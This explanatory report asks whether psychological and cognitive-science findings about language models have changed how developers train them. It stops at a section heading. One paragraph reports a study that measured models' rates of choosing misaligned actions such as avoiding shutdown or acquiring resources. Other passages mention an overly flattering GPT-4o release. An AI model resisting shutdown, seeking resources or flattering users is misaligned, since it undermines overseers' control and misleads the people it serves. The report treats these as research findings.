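# Whether Cognitive-Science Findings About Language Models Changed How They Are Trained

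## What the question asks and how a finding could reach training

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict how a passage continues from very large amounts of text. Further training turns them into assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Since the early 2020s, psychologists, cognitive scientists and the companies that build these models have tested them with methods designed for studying people. They have given models reasoning problems that human volunteers often get wrong, asked them how sure they are of their answers, had them fill in personality questionnaires, and told them stories in which one character holds a false belief. It is harder to find out whether any of the results changed how a developer trains its models, because most of the evidence is held inside companies.

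### What counts as a finding

A cognitive-science finding about a model is a result about its behaviour obtained with the concepts or methods of psychology or cognitive science. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed the name "machine psychology" for this kind of work and distinguished it from two other ways of studying models. Mechanistic interpretability traces how a model's internal numbers produce an output. Benchmarks score performance, mainly so that developers can compare and improve systems. Machine psychology examines only inputs and outputs, to learn what a pattern of answers reveals about the process behind it.

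The method follows that of a laboratory experiment. A researcher supposes that a model has some capacity, predicts how systems with and without it would answer, and adds controls to rule out other ways of reaching the same answer. Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes, because a model that fails one version of a task may still have the ability being tested, just as people who can do arithmetic sometimes get easy sums wrong.

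Questionnaires are weaker evidence than experiments. A model's answers about its own personality or morals shift with the wording of the prompt, so Hagendorff and colleagues advise reading them as facts about the model under a particular prompt. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a study of how well models' self-descriptions match their behaviour, adds that psychological tasks carry cultural assumptions that may not transfer to machines, and that the test items may have appeared in a model's training text. A developer therefore has good reason not to change training in response to a result that may be an artefact of the test.

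Some research that draws on cognitive science falls outside the definition. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a network of 27 million parameters in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out details. They modelled this arrangement on the different timescales at which regions of the brain operate. The work doesn't count here because its design was based on facts about brains and didn't depend on a finding about how a language model behaves.

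Another line of work uses language models to study people. In some studies, a researcher gives the model an age, a gender and a level of education and asks it to answer a survey as such a person would. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, examine when such answers support conclusions about real populations. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that models cannot replace human participants. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, consider a related use of models, as theories of human thought, and conclude that matching human behaviour well is not enough for a model to explain it.

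A study that uses language models in place of people can also produce a finding about the models. Hullman and colleagues cite an attempt to repeat 156 published experiments with models as the participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in human samples. This is a warning for anyone hoping to replace volunteers with models. It is also relevant to this report because models apparently tend to produce an effect whether or not people show one.

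The definition doesn't specify who runs the study, and this affects the answer. Some findings come from universities and others from AI laboratories that borrow psychological methods, and the two groups overlap. For example, *Machine Psychology* lists eight authors, four of them affiliated with Google DeepMind. If only outside academics count, a finding has to get from a journal to a company's training staff, who may never read it. If a laboratory's own studies also count, the people who discovered a behaviour may be colleagues of the people who choose the training data, and findings will seem more influential for that reason alone. A fair answer has to record who did the work in each case.

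### Where a finding could enter

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining text, supervised examples and reward signals all change the weights. A behaviour specification or a release test changes them only if the developer then trains the model on what the document specifies or the test reveals. A system prompt does not change them.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a developer acting on a finding could add, remove or repeat some of that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such a change would have a lasting effect. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the material about AI systems. They supplemented one model's ordinary training text with synthetic documents,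 about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them a misaligned choice such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

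The gap remained after identical further training. With a system prompt requesting helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the rates were then 34% and 9%. The hypothesis came more from AI safety than from psychology, and multiple-choice answers from fairly small models are quite different from the conduct of a commercial assistant. Still, the experiment shows that a choice about pretraining text can have an effect that later stages do not remove.

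Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training as starting with supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. A finding could enter here as new examples. If tests showed that a model sounds certain when it is guessing, the developer could write responses that express doubt and train on those. This stage is not strictly separate from pretraining, since developers can also train a finished base model on more documents. Anthropic has done this in its alignment research with stories and with texts that discuss who Claude is, and treats it as a different method from training on chat transcripts.

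In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI says it tries to reward correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written principles, and answers that users like. The weight given to each signal shapes the result as much as the choice of signals. One common source of reward is a preference model, which learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked to predict which answer a judge would prefer. A psychological finding could lead the developer to change the judges' instructions, add a new kind of pair, or reduce the weight of a signal that rewards the wrong thing.

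Developers often base training data and rewards on a behaviour specification, a written account of how their model should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company is training its models to align to the principles in the document. Anthropic uses its specification, which it calls a constitution, at various stages of training, and has Claude construct synthetic training data from it. The document is also used to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). A psychologist who changed a sentence in one of these documents might therefore eventually change a model, but only if training made the model follow the new text. When OpenAI revised its specification to discourage flattery, The Decoder noted that it remained to be seen whether the next models would follow it.

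Release tests come near the end. OpenAI describes automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests and small trials with real users. A finding that becomes one of these tests can stop a launch or send a model back for more training, but it can also produce only a score. In spring 2025, OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to block releases. Tests can also be based on a specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite that measures how well OpenAI's models follow the *Model Spec*.

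The system prompt is the text a developer places before every conversation. Editing it can change a model's manner within hours. When OpenAI had to fix an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, it first edited the system prompt and then restored the previous version of the model, so the immediate fix involved no new training. A finding that leads to such an edit has had a practical effect, but it has not led to a training decision.

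### Ways of using research

Scholars of government have long had the same difficulty telling when research has had an effect. Carol Weiss, who studied how officials use social science, described seven models of research use in 1979. *Use of post-graduate students' research in evidence informed health policies* sorts them into linear models, in which knowledge feeds fairly directly into a decision, and complex ones, in which it mixes with politics, experience and judgement. Later scholars used a shorter list. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* (Walker, Vick and colleagues, 2021) credits Weiss with the original typology and a later author, Pelz, with the three labels now in general use: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic.

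To see how they differ, suppose a university group reports that a company's model gives 90% as its confidence on a set of questions but answers only 60% of them correctly.

Instrumental use means that research determines a decision. For example, a training team might read a paper and then add a penalty for confident wrong answers to the next round of reinforcement learning.

Conceptual use means that research changes how people think. Nobody acts on the paper directly, but over the following year the engineers come to see overconfidence as a separate fault from being wrong, and they include questions with no known answer the next time they assemble training data.

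Symbolic use means citing research to justify a decision already made. For example, a company might decide for legal reasons to make its model more hesitant, then cite a paper as justification in the launch announcement.

Weiss thought instrumental use was uncommon. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes her as saying that it "takes an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances for research to influence policy decisions directly". More often, she held, ideas from many studies slowly filter into the way officials define their problems. She did not think this was always good, because such ideas may be oversimplified or wrong by the time they reach officials. An AI team that controls its own training data can act on a paper without a vote or a coalition, so instrumental use may well be easier there than Weiss found it to be in government.

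Conceptual use is much harder to document. *What are health professionals' intentions toward using research and products of research* describes a study in which nurses could readily give examples of instrumental use but could not tell conceptual from symbolic use. The National Research Council says that an observer has no access to what users of research are thinking, and that the users themselves can probably not draw sharp distinctions either. A search of public documents will therefore identify instrumental use best. It will miss some conceptual use and may mistake a symbolic citation for evidence of real influence.

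### How strong the evidence is

A traceable effect is a link from a finding to a training decision that public documents support. The support can be weak or strong, and a scale of four steps separates the cases:

1. The finding and a later change in a model concern the same topic, and nothing but the order of events connects them.
2. The developer cites the finding or adopts its vocabulary, for instance in a specification or in a system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards that comes out at its release.
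3. The developer says that the finding shaped training.
4. A controlled comparison, between versions of a model that differ only in the change the finding suggested, shows the effect.

A citation at the second step may be purely symbolic. The third step is much stronger evidence, but it rests on the developer's word, and "shaped" can mean anything from a new reward signal to a remark in a meeting. The fourth step establishes cause and effect, but not adoption by itself. For example, Tice and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on models they had trained for the purpose. Their result is good evidence that the method works, but it is not evidence that any company used it in a product. The most convincing case would have both a developer's statement and a controlled comparison.

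The first step deserves very little weight. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the first year after its launch, or about one every ten weeks, so almost any paper on chatbot behaviour from that year was soon followed by an update. Each update also combined many small adjustments. When one update went wrong, OpenAI's own staff, who had the training records, could at first say only that several changes may have contributed together. An outsider who knows only the dates of a paper and an update has far less evidence. The paper and the fix may also both have been prompted by the same user complaints, or the developer may have known of the problem from internal work well before anyone published on it.

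Models' behaviour can also change without anyone intending it. Hagendorff and colleagues report that human-like reasoning biases, frequent in earlier models, had largely disappeared from the newest ones they reviewed. They offer two explanations, neither of which requires developers to have trained the biases away deliberately. The newer models may reason well enough that the puzzles no longer challenge them, or the puzzles may have leaked into the training text. If the puzzles leaked, psychological research did reach the weights of those models, but it came in with the rest of the training data and nobody had chosen it for its findings.

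## The view that psychological tests help improve models

Supporters of machine psychology argue that if psychological experiments can show why a language model makes a mistake, developers can use that knowledge to build a better one. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, state this aim explicitly and draw recommendations for future models from their results. Hagendorff and colleagues are more cautious and put understanding before performance. They still expect this understanding to help researchers predict where a model will fail and how it would perform with different training data, which would clearly be useful to developers.

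### What an experiment adds to a score

A benchmark score is usually the share of questions a model answered correctly. In *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary on the work of Binz and Schulz, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) point out that many popular benchmarks contain accidental correlations, so a model can be right for the wrong reasons. They add that AI systems with human-level scores have rarely performed at a human level more broadly. A low score is not very informative either, because different faults can lower it by the same amount.

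Experimenters try to change one thing at a time. *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023) gives an example from a test of common sense that Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2012. A trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and the model has to identify what is too small, which is the suitcase. If "small" becomes "large", the answer becomes the trophy. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so a model that picks its answer from the words they share will get one of them wrong.

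Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* (2024) describes similar work on simple ciphers by the Princeton cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths and colleagues. GPT-4 could decode a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet but not one that shifts each letter 12 places, a difference that a single score for ciphers would have hidden. The procedure is the same, but people commonly use the 13-place version online. This suggests that GPT-4 relied on familiarity with that version and had no general method for shifting letters.

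### The experiments on GPT-3

Binz and Schulz treated GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as a participant in psychology experiments. They began with twelve vignettes, which are short scenarios followed by a question. In one, participants read that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or both a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but people often choose it, and so did GPT-3. It answered six of the twelve correctly, and its other six answers were mistakes that people also make.

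These results looked human until Binz and Schulz altered the vignettes. One problem concerns a taxi accident in a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green. GPT-3 handled the standard question well, but when they asked how likely it was that the cab was black, it answered 20%. Another problem shows four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7 and asks which ones to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, though most people get this problem wrong. When the same cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K.

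The altered versions mattered because the original vignettes are famous, and GPT-3's training text probably included them or something like them. GPT-3 could therefore have answered the originals correctly from memory rather than by reasoning. Changing the order of the cards doesn't change the logic, so a model that had worked out the answer should have given it again.

To avoid the problem of memorization, Binz and Schulz used tasks that a computer program generates new each time. They gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between two gambles. The largest version did better than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of the six biases they tested for. One was a preference for a guaranteed payment over a risky one worth slightly more on average.

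The bandit task, named after slot machines, is a better example of what a score can fail to show. A player chooses repeatedly between two machines with varying payouts and tries to collect as much as possible. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, so that the player sees either two payouts from each machine or three from one and one from the other. The player then makes one free choice in a short game or six in a long game. Trying the less familiar machine is useful mainly when the player has later choices in which to use what they learn. People pick it more often on their first free choice in a long game than in a short one, as they should if they are exploring on purpose.

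Binz and Schulz measured performance as regret, the gap between the expected payout of the best option and that of the option chosen. GPT-3 had an average regret of 2.72, against 3.24 for people, so it would have ranked above them on a leaderboard. But it lacked a strategy that people used, which was to try the less familiar machine more often when the game was long. GPT-3 sometimes chose the machine with the lower average payout, which is a crude way of exploring, but it didn't do this more in long games either.

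Another task tested two explanations of how GPT-3 learns. GPT-3 chose between two spaceships, each of which went to its own usual planet 70% of the time and to the other spaceship's 30%, and then traded with aliens there for treasure. After finding treasure on the less likely planet, a player who repeats whatever worked will take the same spaceship again, while a player who has learned the routes will switch, because the other spaceship goes to that planet more often. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after such a trip, which suggests that it used what it had learned about the routes.

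GPT-3 failed the test of causal reasoning. It read descriptions of 20 wine casks in which substances A, B and C were present or absent, and was then told how the substances were related. In one version, A produces both B and C. Finding B in a new cask then makes C more likely, since A is probably there too, but adding B by hand has no effect on C. In the other version, B produces A and A produces C, so adding B makes C as likely as finding B does. GPT-3 gave the right answer about adding B in the first version, but made identical predictions in the second. Binz and Schulz concluded that it had ignored the information about causes and that its earlier success was probably an accident, which the first version alone could not have shown.

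They also checked whether the wording had produced the results. GPT-3 explored in a largely similar way across twelve versions of the bandit task. The main exception came when they replaced the casino with a story about investments, which in some versions led GPT-3 to favour the more familiar option even more strongly.

### From an explanation to a remedy

The argument that psychology can improve models depends on three claims: that experiments show why a model makes errors, that knowing why suggests what to change, and that developers want such advice and will act on it. No advocate makes the argument in quite this form, but Binz and Schulz defend parts of it, as do Hagendorff and colleagues.

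There is decent evidence that experiments can show how a model solves a task. Binz and Schulz's bandit results count against deliberate exploration as the reason for GPT-3's good score, and they got these results without access to its weights. It is harder to identify the feature of training that produced the behaviour. They suggest that GPT-3 explored poorly and misunderstood causes because it had only read text, while people learn by asking questions and acting on the world. This is plausible, but they didn't train one model on text and another through interaction and compare them. In the preprint of the study, Binz and Schulz (2022) also reported that GPT-3 tended to choose whichever option it had seen more often. They attributed this partly to next-word prediction, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again soon, but this was also a conjecture.

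Shiffrin and Mitchell made much the same criticism at the time. They called the study an admirable first step and thought the approach could bring a "sea change" in how people evaluate AI, if it could be shown to produce deep understanding. But they regretted that the results didn't explain why GPT-3 succeeded or failed when it did. They found this understandable, because behavioural scientists have used such experiments on people for more than a century and still have a long way to go. Such slow progress is discouraging for a training team that has to decide on its next run within months.

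The best support for a link to training comes from Chan and colleagues (2022), another study that Hagendorff and colleagues cite. It traced in-context learning to training data in which items appear in clusters instead of being spread evenly, and in which many kinds of item are rare. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. Developmental psychology had inspired this line of work. Such a result is far more useful to developers than a list of biases, because they can change the data. Hagendorff and colleagues make this point too, but they report no company that rearranged its training text in response.

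Binz and Schulz propose a much less specific remedy. They recommend that researchers let models interact with the world instead of relying only on larger models fed with passive text. This gives a training team a direction but doesn't specify what data to add or what behaviour to reward. Reinforcement learning resembles what they recommend, since the model learns from its own attempts, but the method is older than their paper. *The Mind in the Machine*, a survey by Liu, Gong and colleagues of 175 papers on psychology in language-model research, names 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues among the method's foundations.

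Liu and colleagues make the bolder claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback puts into practice the theory of operant conditioning, which holds that rewards strengthen behaviour and punishments weaken it. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to produce responses that people preferred. The training method and the theory do share a principle, but Liu and colleagues don't show that OpenAI's engineers took the method from psychology. Even if the engineers had, the theory would not be a finding about a language model, because Thorndike and Skinner developed it long before language models existed.

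The survey's other examples of training are closer to experiments than to product decisions. Researchers took ideas about people and tried them on models, using child-directed speech as training text, tasks that become harder in stages, and a module based on theories of human working memory. In their discussion of data, pretraining and post-training, Liu and colleagues identify no developer that tested its model with a psychological method and then changed the training because of the result.

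Developers can also remove an error without knowing what caused it. Hagendorff and colleagues report that human-like biases declined in retests of models newer than GPT-3, which may be an example. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 made significantly fewer cognitive errors than older GPT models. The researchers who ran it thought heavier use of reinforcement learning from human feedback was the most plausible reason. If they were right, a general training method reduced the errors, and the psychological tests measured the improvement afterwards. These retests cover biases and similar errors, so they don't show whether newer models explore more deliberately in the bandit task.

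The remaining claim is that developers want psychological explanations and will use them. Binz and Schulz assume this, and Hagendorff and colleagues mostly do too. The latter group includes Google DeepMind researchers, but they could be interested in the method long before the company's training staff had any use for it.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In 2026 Google DeepMind published a plan, based on cognitive science, for testing how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence, by which it means systems with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The plan, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other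 two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

They propose giving each system many tasks for every faculty, and giving the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. They want the tasks kept private, to keep the answers out of training data, and audited by an independent party.

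Burnell and colleagues write that cognitive evaluations can "help explain model failures and inform model improvements". This is close to the advocates' argument, and it comes from a company that trains its own models. They also ask for tasks that each isolate one faculty, so that testers can diagnose a weakness precisely. If a system searches the internet during a test of historical knowledge, for example, the test would measure its search ability instead of its memory.

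Unlike the GPT-3 experiments, their framework by design measures only what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Binz and Schulz had argued for psychological experiments because such experiments show how a model solves a task. Under the framework, GPT-3's performance in the bandit task would have counted as better than the average human player's, and its failure to explore would have shown up only if someone had written a separate task to test exploration.

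The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and contains no results from real ones. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how a weakness in a given faculty affects real-world work, and they report large gaps in the available tests. In the announcement, Burnell and Kelly (2026) call cognitive science "one important piece of the puzzle" and invite outside researchers to write tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with $200,000 in prizes from Google DeepMind. Neither the paper nor the announcement describes a change to how the company trains any of its models.

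## The view that the findings remain descriptions

Several groups of researchers argue that human psychological tests often produce misleading results when given to language models. If they are right, the results give developers little to act on. They mainly criticise the researchers who run the tests and the people who read a high score as a sign of a human-like mind. They say very little about how companies train models, so the argument that such findings can only describe a model has to be inferred from their work.

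### What a score means

*Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) drew seven requirements from professional standards for testing people and checked 25 studies of language models against them. Four concern whether a test gives stable scores, whether it measures what it is supposed to, whether its format suits the test taker, and whether the test taker could have seen the items beforehand. The other three concern comparisons between models, translations, and whether others could repeat the procedure. None of the studies provided evidence on all seven, and most provided no evidence that the test was valid for a language model. The grading was lenient, since evidence for any one kind of validity was enough for the top grade.

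A construct is a characteristic, such as anxiety or extraversion, that psychologists infer from what people say and do. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to. On one strict definition, a test is valid only if the characteristic exists in the test taker and differences in it cause differences in the score. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) applies this definition to the statement "I worry about the future". Anxiety in people depends on an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that can come to harm, and nobody has shown that current models have any of these. A model could agree with the statement just because similar sentences often appear together in its training text.

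Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving human psychological tests to language models to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it was dead. They point out that the designers of a psychological test give draft questions to a sample of people, check which answers vary together, and drop or rewrite the questions that don't fit. The finished test is therefore calibrated for the population they sampled, such as English-speaking adults.

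Before comparing two groups on a test, a psychologist should check for measurement invariance, which means that the test works the same way in both. Sühr and colleagues write the condition as F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where X is the answers, ξ is the trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of answers. People with the same level of the trait should give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. If "inventive" is a compliment in one country but implies "unreliable" in another, equally inventive people will answer differently and the comparison fails.

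Sühr and colleagues give the example of a statement from a Big Five personality test, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. The strength of the link between a trait and an answer is called a loading, and its square gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. In a sample of 470 people the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variation. When they gave GPT-4 the test 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for about 6%, and the answer was linked almost as strongly to neuroticism (0.24). They had to leave out 18 of the test's 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

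This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 470 people had different personalities, while the 100 runs came from a single model and differed largely because of the randomness in how it picks words. One would expect a low loading from such data even if the model had some stable disposition. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they add that earlier work created variation in other ways, such as by assigning the model different personas, and didn't find measurement invariance either.

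### Leaked items, changed wording and retired versions

Questionnaires can leak into training text, as the famous vignettes given to GPT-3 probably did. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for this in 21 models, using four popular questionnaires on personality, values, morals and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They removed the key word from each item and asked the models to restore it. GPT-5 got 79% of the words right, against an average of 39%. They also asked the models to choose answers that would produce a particular score. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.1 points per item, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

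Some of their other evidence is weaker. The models could nearly always say which trait an item measures, but a reader who had never seen the questionnaire could probably guess that a statement about being talkative concerns extraversion. When Han and colleagues gave only the questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models' attempts to write out the item were on average no closer to the original than a general description of the trait would be, though GPT-5 came much closer. The study therefore makes a strong case for contamination in some models, but it doesn't show that they all memorized the questionnaires or that a model steers towards a flattering score without being asked.

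The usual precaution is to rewrite the items. Nine of the 25 studies that Löhn and colleagues reviewed did this, but only one of the nine showed that the new items still worked as the old ones had. A rewritten test needs its own evidence of validity because it is in effect a new test.

Small changes in wording can also alter the result. Lin describes a study in which GPT models were given moral dilemmas and seemed to prefer saving more lives over fewer and people over animals. When other researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed. A developer who wanted to correct the models' moral preferences would have to decide which set of answers to correct.

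Some changes to a questionnaire affect a model's answers much more than others. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as people. When they reversed the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, many models changed their answers. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. An experimenter can make a model give the same answers every time by turning off the randomness in its output, but Löhn and colleagues note that this captures only a small part of what the model might say.

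Finally, the model may no longer be in use when the paper comes out. Only two of the 25 studies fully met the requirement for a procedure others can repeat, because most tested commercial models that the owner could withdraw at any time. Binz and Schulz published their experiments on GPT-3 in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. Sühr and colleagues' 2026 paper relies on a 2023 version of GPT-4.

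This is a serious difficulty for outside scientists but a smaller one for a developer, who can rerun a published test on the newest model. However, publishing a test's items also makes them available as training text. *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (Ivanova, 2023) gives the example of a widely discussed theory-of-mind test. GPT-4 did well on it, but by then the test and its critics' variations had been public for so long that the score was no longer informative.

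### When scores and behaviour disagree

Even with some doubt about what a questionnaire measures, a developer could use its score if it predicted how the model would treat users. Jung and colleagues tested this by pairing each questionnaire with a realistic task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted stereotyped words that can affect hiring. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities. The researchers used pairs of requests that differed only in the user's race and checked whether the models sent white users to better-off areas than Black users. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager.

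The scores predicted behaviour poorly on all three, and for sexism and racism, models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but described female candidates in its letters as "warm" and "generous", praise that can count against a woman applying for a job. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to score lower for racism but give more unequal housing advice.

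This is the strongest evidence for the view that the findings can't guide training. A company that used the sexism questionnaire to choose between two versions of a model might well pick the one that writes the more biased letters. It would not have caught the problem with a common validity check, because the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" may set off a model's safeguards, while a request for a reference letter does not. They used only one task for each trait, and results on other tasks might match the questionnaire scores better.

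### From an invalid test to a training decision

Suppose a developer trains a model until it scores lower on an anxiety questionnaire. Without knowing what the score measured, nobody can tell what the training changed, and the model may only have learned to fill in that questionnaire differently. Sühr and colleagues make a similar point about MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions would raise its average score, but they think it absurd to say this would increase its general intelligence.

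That is a good reason not to use questionnaire scores as a training target. But findings from psychology can still be useful for training even if they don't measure a human trait. If a model sends Black users to poorer neighbourhoods than white users who make the same request, the developer should fix it, whether or not anything inside the model should be called "racism". The researchers found this behaviour by asking how a human prejudice might appear in a model's work, so psychology contributed to the finding even though the questionnaire failed.

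Some of the faults that make the tests unreliable also matter to developers. A model whose moral judgements depend on whether the options are called "Case 1" or "(A)" is a poor subject for a psychologist, but it may also give two users different advice for no good reason. Training examples that pair differently worded questions with the same answer might help. Sühr's robot arm has no pulse, but a monitor reading of 70 beats a minute might still lead an engineer to check the motor for a vibration.

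Sühr and colleagues accept that a benchmark can drive progress by ranking models without measuring intelligence or any other trait, provided the models were trained on the same data. So on their account, a developer can use a test to choose between methods without believing that it measures a human characteristic.

Construct validity still affects how much a developer can expect from a fix. If biased reference letters, performance reviews and career advice all had a common cause in the model, training on letters might improve all three. Without evidence of a common cause, the developer has to test each one separately. Questionnaires were appealing partly because one short test might replace many longer ones, but the results of Jung and colleagues are strong evidence against this.

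### Better tests and tests made for AI

Researchers who defend psychological testing accept most of these criticisms but draw a different conclusion. Ivanova says the importance of a model's sensitivity to wording depends on the claim being tested. If the question is whether a model can do a task at all, it may be reasonable to look for the prompt that works best. She also shows that a careless test can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did badly at choosing the verb in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds is/are", where the correct answer is "are". The people in the original study had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen later gave a different model, Chinchilla, some example sentences first, and it did better than people. A developer who acted on the original result might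 have retrained a model when the fault was in the experiment.

Lin replies that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a test score, not to the test itself, so stronger claims need more evidence. Someone who uses a model to sort texts by topic mainly needs to show that it sorts them accurately and reliably. A claim that the model has a personality needs much more evidence, and a claim that it works like a human mind needs more still. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) turns this into a six-stage procedure. Under this approach, a developer who only wants to know whether a model's housing advice is fair does not need most of the evidence that a theory of machine prejudice would require.

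Others look to research on animals. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn that tests designed for humans can overestimate or underestimate what AI systems can do, and they recommend methods from comparative cognition, the study of how different species think. They say one motive for research on AI cognition is to learn what AI can and can't do "so that we can improve it and use it safely". Schulz also co-wrote the paper on the GPT-3 experiments.

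Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop adapting human tests and build new ones, starting from how models differ from one another. Traits such as anxiety or trust might be meaningless for models, and some other traits might make sense only for them. Löhn and colleagues also suggest separate constructs for language models. Jung and colleagues would keep the psychological theory but replace the questionnaires with tasks that resemble real use.

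Calibrating a test for language models is difficult because it requires a population, and nobody has settled whether a model counts as one individual or many. When Sühr and colleagues wrote, one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. A sample of current models also soon goes out of date.

Researchers who study models have an advantage over those who study people because they can change the subject they are testing. Sühr and colleagues propose altering a model's weights or training data and checking whether its test score changes as the theory predicts. They want this as evidence that the test is valid, but developers would also learn from it which changes in training affect the behaviour. If researchers built tests this way, much the same experiment could both validate a test and show how to train against a fault.

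### Could not, or did not

The view that the findings remain descriptions combines two claims. The first is that the findings could not guide training, because the tests are too poor to justify a decision. The second is that they did not guide training, whatever their quality. Neither claim implies the other, since a company can act on a bad test or ignore a good one.

None of the critics discussed here makes the first claim in full. Löhn and colleagues advise against comparing models' scores with people's, and Sühr and colleagues advise against treating a model's score as a measure of a human trait. Jung and colleagues want better tests because biased models could do harm once people use them. These criticisms bear on whether a developer should trust a particular result, but they don't rule out training a model to correct a fault that someone has measured directly.

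Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest address their warnings to psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), subtitled "What Could Possibly Go Wrong?". In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, they object to artificial participants, as Schröder and colleagues do. They also object to treating AI systems as theories of the mind and to the hope of automating science. Guest gives the example of tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. A ship's captain could use the tables without knowing about the moon's gravity. The lack of an explanation similarly matters less to a developer, who may need to know only when a model goes wrong.

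The second claim is even harder to find. *Advancing Perception in Artificial Intelligence through Principles of Cognitive Science* (2023), a review of AI research that draws on the study of the mind, comes closest. It says two themes from psychology have had "limited reach in AI research", but it is discussing psychological ideas in general, not what happened to findings about language models.

There is some indirect evidence for the second claim. Löhn and colleagues report that most of the 25 studies they reviewed set out only to analyse models and perhaps diagnose particular traits. They mention only one that examined further training as a way to change the results. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also said in *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) that human psychology tests rest on many assumptions that may not hold for language models. Her doubts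 would have been a reason for caution, but they don't show what the company's training teams did. The 25 studies all date from June 2022 to September 2023, and their aims can't show whether a developer later used the results.

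## The view that a finding must first become an evaluation

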